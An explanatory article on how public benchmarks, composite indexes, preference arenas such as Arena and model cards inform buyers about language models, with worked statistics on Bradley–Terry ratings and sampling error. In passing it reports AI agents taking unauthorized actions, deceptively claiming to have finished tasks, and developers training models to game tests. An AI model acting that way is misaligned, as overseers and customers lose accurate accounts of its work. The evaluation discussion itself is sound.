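# Public benchmarks and leaderboards as pre-purchase signals about language model behavior

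## What can a buyer find out in public before choosing a model?

People mainly use public benchmarks and leaderboards to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, before paying for one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by one or more scores. Buyers rely on them because a model consists of billions of numbers, usually kept on the developer's servers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how it will answer a customer.

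A buyer needs to learn about a model's capability and its disposition. Capability is what the model can do at its best, such as repairing a program or working through a refund procedure. Disposition is how it tends to behave, such as whether it flatters users and whether it is honest. Honesty here means saying what the model itself holds to be true, which is different from being accurate.

Two equally capable models can have very different dispositions. Arcalea's *Your AI Will Cheat on Its Own Test* describes a business competition that Andon Labs ran between AI agents, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus tied for first place. Sol approved about 71% of refund requests and paid customers $655 over six runs, while Opus approved roughly 10% and paid $8.54. A retailer who saw only the final standings would have missed this difference. However, six runs is a small sample, and a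 generous refund policy isn't necessarily an honest one, since some customers request refunds they aren't owed.

When a support model gives a customer the wrong return deadline, it can be hard to tell from that answer alone whether the model lacked the correct deadline or had it and said something else to end the conversation. A test that marks answers right or wrong scores both failures the same.

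### Four kinds of public signal

The simplest signal is a result on a single benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, runs each task three times and reports the average success rate: 59.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Those figures cover only these 66 tasks, and the scoring rule matters as much as the tasks do. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests models on 657 office jobs, including customer support, in simulated business applications. Astra scores 68.5% when unfinished jobs earn partial credit and any job in which the agent breaks a guardrail (a condition it must leave intact) earns zero. It scores 41.6% when only fully completed jobs count, which is the figure a firm needs if it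 wants whole jobs done.

Outside testers choose which models and tests to report, while a developer chooses the results on its own launch page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Developers don't have to include tests on which a rival does better.

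A composite index combines several benchmarks into one score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. The company runs the tests and sets the weights, giving a quarter each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge across nine benchmarks. The combined score therefore can't be read as a percentage, particularly as one of the heaviest components is a rescaled rating from head-to-head comparisons. Almost all of the index measures capability. The component closest to honesty rewards models for not giving wrong answers when they lack the right one. It carries 5% of the weight, so a model that cut its hallucination rate by 20 percentage points would gain one point.

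Scores on such an index can be compared only within one version. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on September 1, the highest it had measured until then. Two revisions of the index later, the same model scored 53 because the company had introduced harder tests.

On a preference arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote, and the site's operator ranks the models from those votes, without an answer key. The largest is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on 9.2 million votes about everyday chat, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, so a 7-point lead means winning about 51 votes in 100.

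Arena's users write the prompts and vote, while the company decides which models to list. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the public ranking includes only models that are publicly available or soon will be, and a developer cannot stop the test of a released model once it has begun. Developers may also test unreleased versions under anonymous labels and receive those results privately. An Arena score measures what voters like, which can differ from what benchmarks measure. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on version 5 of the Intelligence Index when that version appeared. Four weeks later, no OpenAI model was in the top fifteen of Arena's text ranking, although Astra had been listed there since September.

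The fourth kind of signal is the model card, a document that a developer issues with a model to describe its intended uses, its limits and the tests it went through. Large developers' cards usually include some results on safety or honesty, such as how often the model agreed with a user's mistake in a set of constructed conversations. The developer designs or selects the test, runs it and decides what to publish. These results are most useful for comparing a model with the same developer's previous one, because competitors have seldom run the same test.

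Developers also publish such findings outside model cards. Anthropic (2026) described misbehavior that its researchers found in AI agents in the summer of 2026 by deliberately looking for it under controlled conditions. Such a search can show that a behavior occurs, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Developers also make claims without presenting evidence. OpenAI's launch page, for example, presents Astra as the best-aligned model in the world, meaning the one whose behavior best fits what people intend.

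Outside testers have recently started ranking models by disposition too. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced an Alignment Index that draws on real sessions with AI agents and counts unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of having finished a task. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on another tracker, which found large differences in how leading models behave as agents; open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. Such a ranking can be narrower than its name suggests. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It does not yet cover sycophancy or deception, which are listed under future scope.

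### Qualities a buyer can see, try or only trust

Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them, and these categories help describe what public benchmarks and leaderboards have to achieve. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine before purchase, such as the cut of a coat, from experience qualities, which a buyer discovers through use, such as the taste of canned fish. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot readily judge even after use. In their example, a patient recovers from having an appendix removed but still does not know whether the operation was necessary, and finding out requires paying for more information.

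The difference affects how well a market disciplines its sellers. A seller who disappoints a buyer on an experience quality loses the next sale, but the buyer may never notice poor performance on a credence quality and may return satisfied.

Five traits of a language model sort as follows.

| Trait | Kind of quality | How a buyer learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Search | The developer prints it |
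| Coding skill | Mostly experience | The buyer runs the code |
| Tone | Experience | A few conversations are enough |
| Sycophancy | Mostly credence | Someone who has the facts must review the answers |
| Honesty where the user cannot check | Credence | An audit against independent records |

The line between experience qualities, which a buyer can judge through use, and credence qualities, which are hard to judge even after use, is not sharp. Even coding skill is partly a credence quality, because code that runs may hide a security flaw for years. Use can also mislead a buyer about sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts call for correction. A user who hears that a poor business plan is excellent may leave more satisfied than one who hears the truth. A firm with staff to read transcripts can detect sycophancy that a single user would miss, so for that firm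 it is closer to an experience quality.

### When a score is a useful signal

A good test turns an experience quality into a search quality, because buyers can look up beforehand what they could otherwise learn only through use. In principle, a test can do the same for a credence quality, but only if the score varies with that hidden quality and is harder to raise without it than with it.

The requirement about cost goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who used it in 1973 to explain why employers can learn something from a diploma even if the schooling taught nothing useful. The diploma only has to take able students less money or effort to earn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high honesty score brings a developer $10 million in sales. If the maker of an honest model must spend $4 million to reach that score and the maker of a dishonest one $15 million, only the first will try,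 and buyers can identify the honest model by its score. But if the second can train for the test alone for $3 million, both models will score high and buyers won't be able to tell them apart, even if the tester marks every answer correctly. A claim such as "best-aligned" is weaker still, because printing it costs about the same whatever the model is like, and only the risk to the developer's reputation discourages a false one.

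Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula for the link between score and quality:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *s* is the published score, *q* is the hidden quality, and *ξ* is systematic bias, for example from questions that leaked into a model's training data. Random noise is *ε*, and *B* is the benchmark's validity, its power to tell good models apart. The noise enters as *ε*/*B*, so halving the validity quadruples the noise variance. In this mathematical model, a question adds most to *B* when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, and it adds less the more that developers have seen it or trained for it. A question that every leading model answers correctly adds almost nothing. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index in September 2026.

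Repeating a test averages out the noise but doesn't remove the bias. A bias of equal size for every model would preserve the ranking, but bias can distort the ranking when one developer has trained its model harder for the test than another.

The formula is also based on the assumption that the score rises one for one with the quality the buyer cares about. Esposito and Zhang let *q* stand for capability, reliability or safety, but it must be the quality that the test measures. A buyer who treats a coding score as evidence of honesty is therefore making a mistake even if the score has no noise or bias.

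Both requirements become harder to meet once people act on a score. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If sales depend on a ranking, developers will train for whatever the scoring rule rewards, and the easiest way to gain points may not improve the quality the test is meant to measure. How strongly the law applies depends on the test. If models can score only by writing code that works on unseen problems, competition for the score makes them better at programming.

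Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about model training, argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026) that laboratories have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Testers have responded by keeping more of their material private. Between the start of September and the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index that rests on private questions or answers from 20% to 60%, expressly to prevent gaming. But buyers cannot read the private questions either, so they have to trust the tester's account of them. Esposito and Zhang recommend that testers hide the questions in current use but publish their procedures.

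### A retailer chooses a support model

A retailer that wants a model to answer customers and handle refunds might start with price lists. Artificial Analysis reports in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output, with a 90% discount when the model rereads stored text. The retailer could then check Arena's text ranking, which lists costs beside scores. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first at a median of 5 cents per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 29 points lower and costs about 1 cent. A 29-point gap means Carbon would win about 54 of 100 votes against Flash, which hardly seems worth five times the price, so the retailer chooses Flash. Flash's model card might also report few harmful answers and little sycophancy in the developer's own tests.

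The retailer has compared price, popularity and the developer's account of the model's conduct. It still does not know:

- What a conversation will cost. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same blended price per token on Arena's list, yet at the settings shown there the median task costs 14 cents on one and 46 cents on the other.
- Whether the model can finish a refund in the retailer's own software without breaking its rules. Votes on everyday chat do not test this.
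- Whether it will do so every time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds a substantial gap, for all the models it covers, between solving a task at least once in several attempts and solving it on every attempt. If a model handles a certain request correctly nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, the chance that eight customers in a row all get the right result is only 43%.
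- Whether it can tell which cases it will get wrong, so that it can pass them to a human. Princeton's researchers report that models' stated confidence has come to match their average accuracy better, while progress at telling the soluble tasks from the others is uneven.
- How it treats an angry customer with a weak claim, or a polite one with a strong claim.
- Whether it tells customers the truth when the truth loses a sale.
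- Which tests the developer ran and left out of the card, and whether the model will behave under the retailer's instructions as it did in the ones that went in.

A few weeks' trial on old support tickets would give the retailer a fair idea of the cost and the share of refunds completed. Honesty toward customers is harder to check, because a customer who believes a false answer does not complain. Someone has to compare the model's statements with the retailer's records. Darby and Karni define a credence quality as one that takes this kind of costly extra information to judge.

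## How does a preference arena turn votes into a ranking?

The retailer chose Gemini 3.8 Flash because a rival model's 29-point lead on Arena seemed too small to pay for. Whether that was sensible depends on how Arena converts votes into points.

Arena began in early 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The research collective LMSYS hosted it at first, then gave it a separate site in September 2024. *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) describes the move as a step toward independence. The researchers later founded a company around the project, and it shortened its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026.

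### From a prompt to a score

Arena's *How It Works* describes a battle mode in which the site shows a user two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt. The user can vote for either answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. The site reveals the models' names right after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking, so votes between models the user picked by name are excluded.

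The site's software chooses which two models to pair. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, though Arena may show new and leading ones more often. At least one of the two must be publicly available, while the other may be an unreleased test version, called a private variant.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting those votes. Arena found that the votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. It now estimates both biases together with the scores so that they don't skew the scores.

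Arena discards some votes before calculating scores. It caps the number of votes on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes, and it drops conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name (less than 4%). Since September 2025 it has also removed voters whose choices look arbitrary. A public model enters the ranking once it has at least 1,000 votes and a stable score. If those votes date from before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

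### The Bradley–Terry model

The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise votes into one strength score per competitor. If model A has the score *s*<sub>A</sub> and model B the score *s*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that A wins a vote against B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

The formula uses only the difference between the two models' scores, so the general level of scores, about 1,500 for the best current models, has no meaning of its own.

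| Lead in points | Expected votes won out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3 |
| 15 | 52.2 |
| 30 | 54.3 |
| 100 | 64.0 |
| 400 | 90.9 |

Where voters may declare ties, these figures count each tie as half a win. Counting ties narrows the gaps between scores. On Arena's standard board in mid-November 2026, first and tenth place were 29 points apart, compared with 36 on a version that excluded ties.

Arena calculates the scores with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the method. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression finds the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable. It fits all the scores at once, so beating a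 strong opponent raises a model's score more than beating a weak one.

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. A 60% win rate is odds of 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to a 70-point gap in ratings. A is therefore rated 140 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if the two never met. This is how Arena can place models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale.

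The prediction fails if C beats A, which can happen when each model is good at something different. No three scores can then reproduce the results, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each competitor's strength stays the same whatever the opponent or the prompt.

It also assumes that this strength stays the same over time. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) contrasts a score fitted to all votes at once with a running Elo score of the kind used in chess. The running score adapts when conditions change but keeps fluctuating, while the fitted score converges on the true strength, if there is one. Conditions on Arena do change. The battles added in May 2026 included longer and harder prompts and more coding.

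The comparisons must also connect all the models, directly or through shared opponents. If no model in one group had been compared with any model in another, the votes would contain no information about which group was better.

Finally, the votes must be a fair sample. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several ranking systems and found Bradley–Terry accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Otherwise a newcomer could look stronger than it was. They got the most consistent results from Glicko, a system used in e-sports. Also in July 2025, Arena improved its own correction, which gives less weight to more common kinds of battle. The company says this keeps its scores unbiased however it samples the models. The weighting corrects for uneven matchmaking, but it can't make the voters or the prompts representative of a particular buyer's customers.

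### When is one model really ahead?

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprints Arena's rankings every week. Its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for the week ending September 6, 2026, listed Claude Fable 5 first at 1,507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 second at 1,505 ± 4. Ignoring the margins of error, the 2-point lead means Fable 5 would win 50.3% of votes against Opus 4.6. It would win only about 52% against the tenth model, which scored 1,492.

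The number after the ± sign is half the width of a 95% confidence interval. If Arena collected a new set of votes many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true score. Fable's interval ran from 1,502 to 1,512 and Opus's from 1,501 to 1,509, so the votes were compatible with either model having the higher true score.

More votes narrow the interval, but slowly. For evenly matched models, the interval extends on either side of the score by roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving its width takes four times as many votes. By this estimate, separating two models that are 2 points apart would take more than 200,000 votes on each, and Opus 4.6 had 72,099.

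By mid-November, Google had taken the lead. On Arena's own board, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,526 ± 10 after 4,273 votes and Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,522 ± 5 after 20,779. IT之家 rightly reported this as a tie. On November 22, 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena, which means the first-place model would be expected to win about 54 of every 100 votes against the tenth. Only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth.

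Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst rank that a model could hold given all the models' intervals. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end lies above this model's lower end. In mid-November, Carbon's lower end was 1,516. Only Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder had upper ends above that, so Carbon's worst rank was 3 and its spread was 1 to 3. The tenth-ranked model's spread was 4 to 21.

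Arena cautiously counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Muse Wonder scored 1,511 ± 6, so its spread overlapped with Carbon's. But if the two errors are independent, the uncertainty of the 15-point difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, so Carbon was probably ahead. The difference hardly matters for most buyers, since a model with a 15-point lead would get about 52 votes in 100.

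### What style control changes

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which votes came in. A choice of method can change a score by more than that. The clearest example on Arena is style control, which LMSYS (2024) introduced in August 2024. People had been asking why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. One possible reason was that voters liked long answers with headings and bullet points, regardless of content.

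Li and colleagues added four quantities to the regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They divided each difference by the two answers' combined total, so 20 extra words count as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 words but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates how much each quantity raises an answer's odds of winning. A model's score then estimates how it would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

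Length mattered most, and formatting had much smaller effects. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Style control is now the default in Arena's text ranking, and it still changes the order. In late October 2026, the ranking without style control put Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,513, 22 points above the older Claude Fable 5. In mid-November, the default ranking put Fable 5 ahead by 2 points. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was 11th without style control and 31st with it. New votes in the weeks between the two rankings may explain part of Fable 5.1's change, but MiMo's vote count barely changed.

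Li and colleagues acknowledge that the correction has limits. They analyzed existing answers rather than varying length in an experiment. Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so the regression may attribute to length what voters liked about the reasoning. The correction also covers only the four features it counts, so a warm tone, false confidence or flattery can still raise a score. The effects of style also vary between leaderboards. In August 2025, Arena noticed different effects in its ranking of search tools and returned that board to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied them.

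The better version depends on the buyer. The retailer's customers will see the answers at their real length, so the uncontrolled score may better predict which model they would like, though longer answers cost more. The default score is more useful to a firm that plans to set length and layout itself.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena defends its method by pointing to its fresh prompts, real users and anonymous answers. A fixed benchmark's questions can leak into training data, whereas Arena's users keep submitting new ones. They also bring their own tasks, such as writing and coding, and the company argues that this gives a signal of real-world usefulness that no static benchmark can capture alone. Hiding the models' names keeps a famous brand from swaying the vote. Outsiders can check part of the work because the company, then called LMArena, published the code that computes the scores,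 and it releases a fraction of the votes.

This is a good case for measuring what Arena's users like, but it is weaker as evidence about anyone else, because the users are self-selected. In 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across all its rankings. Its FAQ describes its users as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. The programmer Simon Willison describes them more narrowly, as a large community of model enthusiasts, in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

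Their prompts give some support to Willison's point. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues sorted 135,634 votes that Arena had collected between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. More than 1,000 were just a greeting such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner in 79% of those cases, often between nearly identical replies. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a popular trick question.

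Votes on greetings are close to coin flips, so they pull the models' scores together without favoring any model in the long run. A small gap may therefore understate how strongly attentive voters prefer one model, which is a reason for the retailer not to dismiss the 29-point gap altogether.

Votes still tilt toward software, with 3.1 million in Arena's software and IT category on November 22, 2026, a third of the total. Buyers with other needs can look at separate boards. In November 2025, Arena added one for expert prompts (the most demanding 5.5%) and eight for occupational fields, including law, medicine and business. None of the eight is specifically about customer support.

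A narrower board is more relevant but has fewer votes. On one of Arena's small category boards, the leading model scored 1,564 ± 25 after 605 votes. That interval is 50 points wide, the same as the gap between first and 33rd place on the full board in mid-November.

### What the overall score hides

The mix of prompts matters because a single score averages over all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B on programming and 45 of 100 on everything else. If a third of the prompts concern programming, each model wins half the votes overall. A retailer whose customers never ask for code would see a tie, although B wins 55 of 100 votes on the prompts relevant to the retailer.

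Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately within 53 topics and found real differences between these rankings and the overall one. The correlation with the overall ranking, which equals 1 when the orders are identical, exceeded 0.93 for home maintenance but was only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

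The researchers also checked whether voters on mathematics questions chose correct answers. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the answers and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two models agreed. In 23% of these pairs only one answer was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In 67% both were correct, and voters still picked a winner in more than half of those cases. Voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that required precision, such as the discounts and taxes that a retailer's customers ask about.

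Other prompts have no agreed answer. Jung and colleagues identified 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes. In 81 decided votes, one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The answer that took a side won 54% of the time, but the sample is too small for a result that close to even to show a preference. The researchers worry that scores on such questions reflect the values of whoever votes most.

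One proposal is to let buyers choose and weight the topics that matter to them, then see how the ranking changes. In a trial with ten practitioners, one who had considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on their chosen topics. Another saw that a Kimi model had won every vote in one category of mathematics teaching, but ignored the result because there were so few votes.

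## What does a high capability score predict?

A firm that doubts whether Arena's voters resemble its own customers can turn to benchmarks instead. Suppose the firm runs a web shop and wants an AI agent to fix the shop's bugs. It sees that a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that for each problem the model receives a description of the fault and the code as it was before a human fixed it. The model has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch, then runs automated tests that failed because of the fault and others that passed before the patch. The score is the percentage of problems on which all the tests pass.

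The firm may infer that the model will fix about four in five of the firm's bugs. That follows only if the firm would accept any patch that passes the tests, its bugs resemble the 500 problems, and it runs the model as the tester did. These conditions concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. The inference can fail even if the grader applies its rule perfectly. Some of the tests are also too strict, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, because developers wrote them to check one particular change.

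### How designers support their claims

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how carefully benchmark designers link a test to the quality it is meant to measure. The Oxford-led team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Then 29 experts read these papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same set of questions about each.

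| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Scores by exact match with a key, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Draws tasks at random, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned concepts whose meaning experts dispute. The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy arithmetic because students sit it without calculators. A high score therefore wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

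These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The percentages also describe what designers did and reported, but a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never offered evidence of its validity. Buyers therefore also need to know how scores relate to other results.

### Why scores rise together

Different benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings. Benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, correlate only slightly more strongly (0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68). A model that scores well in mathematics therefore usually scores well in coding too.

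Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, connects this pattern to the g factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this factor because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Such a factor is a single quantity that accounts for much of the variation on every test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to estimate how much of the variation in benchmark scores a general capability factor explains. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first sum, or component, explained about half of the variance. The weights on its main benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar, so a model with a high value tends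 to do well on all of them.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from chance. Models ranked high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but comparatively weak at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and GPT-5 was at the bottom, so the component was called "Claudiness". The retailer's refund agent has to operate software, so this component might matter more to the retailer than a slightly higher general score. But these Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may have a different profile.

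Other analysts have found a different number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023. One found a single general factor, and the other found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The result depends partly on which tests and models the analysts include. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

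*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger test with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, supports the idea that capability benchmarks overlap heavily. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with those on other reasoning tests, so the two labels barely distinguished separate abilities. The researchers found similar patterns when they analyzed older and newer models separately. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format such as multiple choice predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. A buyer who sees high scores on five differently named benchmarks therefore has much less evidence than five independent tests would provide.

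Whether the general factor predicts success at an untested task depends on what causes the factor. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a high score also predicts better performance on a firm's unusual task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. A high score would then predict good refund handling only if the developer had trained the model on something similar. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

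The correlations are also likely to be weaker among the models on a buyer's shortlist. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from very different years raises the correlations, because a much newer model beats a much older one on almost any test. If the shortlisted models' scores on one benchmark spread only a third as widely as those of the full set, the standard correction for a narrower range, which assumes a straight-line relationship, would reduce a correlation of 0.73 to about 0.34. Benchmarks are therefore much less reliable for choosing among the top five models than for separating a strong model from a weak one.

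### Saturation and sampling error

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen quickly. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language test on which models surpassed human performance within eighteen months of its introduction. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one.

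Saturation also affects tests that have no fixed maximum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In early 2026 it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

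Even far from saturation, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 76.5% to 83.5%. If the firm's bugs differ from the test's problems, the model's true success rate on those bugs may be well outside this range.

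To compare two models, a buyer needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. For two models that score around 80% on separate sets of 500 questions, that error is about 2.5 points. Testing both on the same questions usually reduces it, since both tend to pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones. In an invented example, only model A solves 35 of the 500 questions, only model B solves 25, and both models get the same result on the rest. A leads by 2 points with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could still easily explain the lead.

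Small tests are much less precise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so the standard error for each model can be as large as 6 points. GPT-6 Astra's 7-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on that benchmark may be real, but a buyer would need task-by-task results to know.

Scores are also better for ranking models than for measuring how much better one is than another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. For the web shop, a rise from 80% to 90% would halve the number of failed repairs its staff have to deal with, even though it might look like a modest improvement.

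### The same model under different settings

A model's score also depends on the settings the tester uses. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists GPT-6 Astra six times, once without reasoning and once at each of five reasoning levels from "low" to "max". Reasoning is text the model writes to work through a problem before answering, and the developer charges for it. Epoch AI used each model's highest score across such settings when it calculated the general factor. Its results therefore describe models at their highest-scoring settings, which may cost more than a firm wants to pay.

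A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each question. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* reports results for its research agent on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. The agent averaged 67.4% with one attempt per question and 72.6% when the tester pooled 64 attempts into one answer. On the hardest questions, pooling raised the score from 47.6% to 58.0%. OpenAI also found that the agent did better on expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls, such as web searches. A support model normally gets one attempt at a customer's question, so the single-attempt score is more relevant.

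The wording of the prompt can even change how models rank. Desai and colleagues asked questions without examples, whereas an earlier project, HELM, included worked examples in its prompts. On four benchmarks that required an exact written answer, the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on ten others. These numbers are rough because only three models appeared in both projects. The low correlation is probably due to the format of the answers. A model that solves the problem but writes "12 dollars" where the answer key has "12" can lose the point.

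### Do scores carry over to real work?

There is fairly good evidence that a high capability score predicts performance on work that resembles an exam. *TRUEBench* (2025) tests models on requests that people might make to a productivity assistant. Its ranking of models correlated at over 0.9 with two tests of expert knowledge and reasoning, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and at 0.74 with Arena's ranking. By contrast, in the comparisons in *On the Measure of a Model* (2025), models that do well on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI don't consistently do well on Arena or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. Knowledge tests may have more in common with office requests than puzzles do. Both papers compare scores with other scores, not with employers' decisions about whether to use a model's work.

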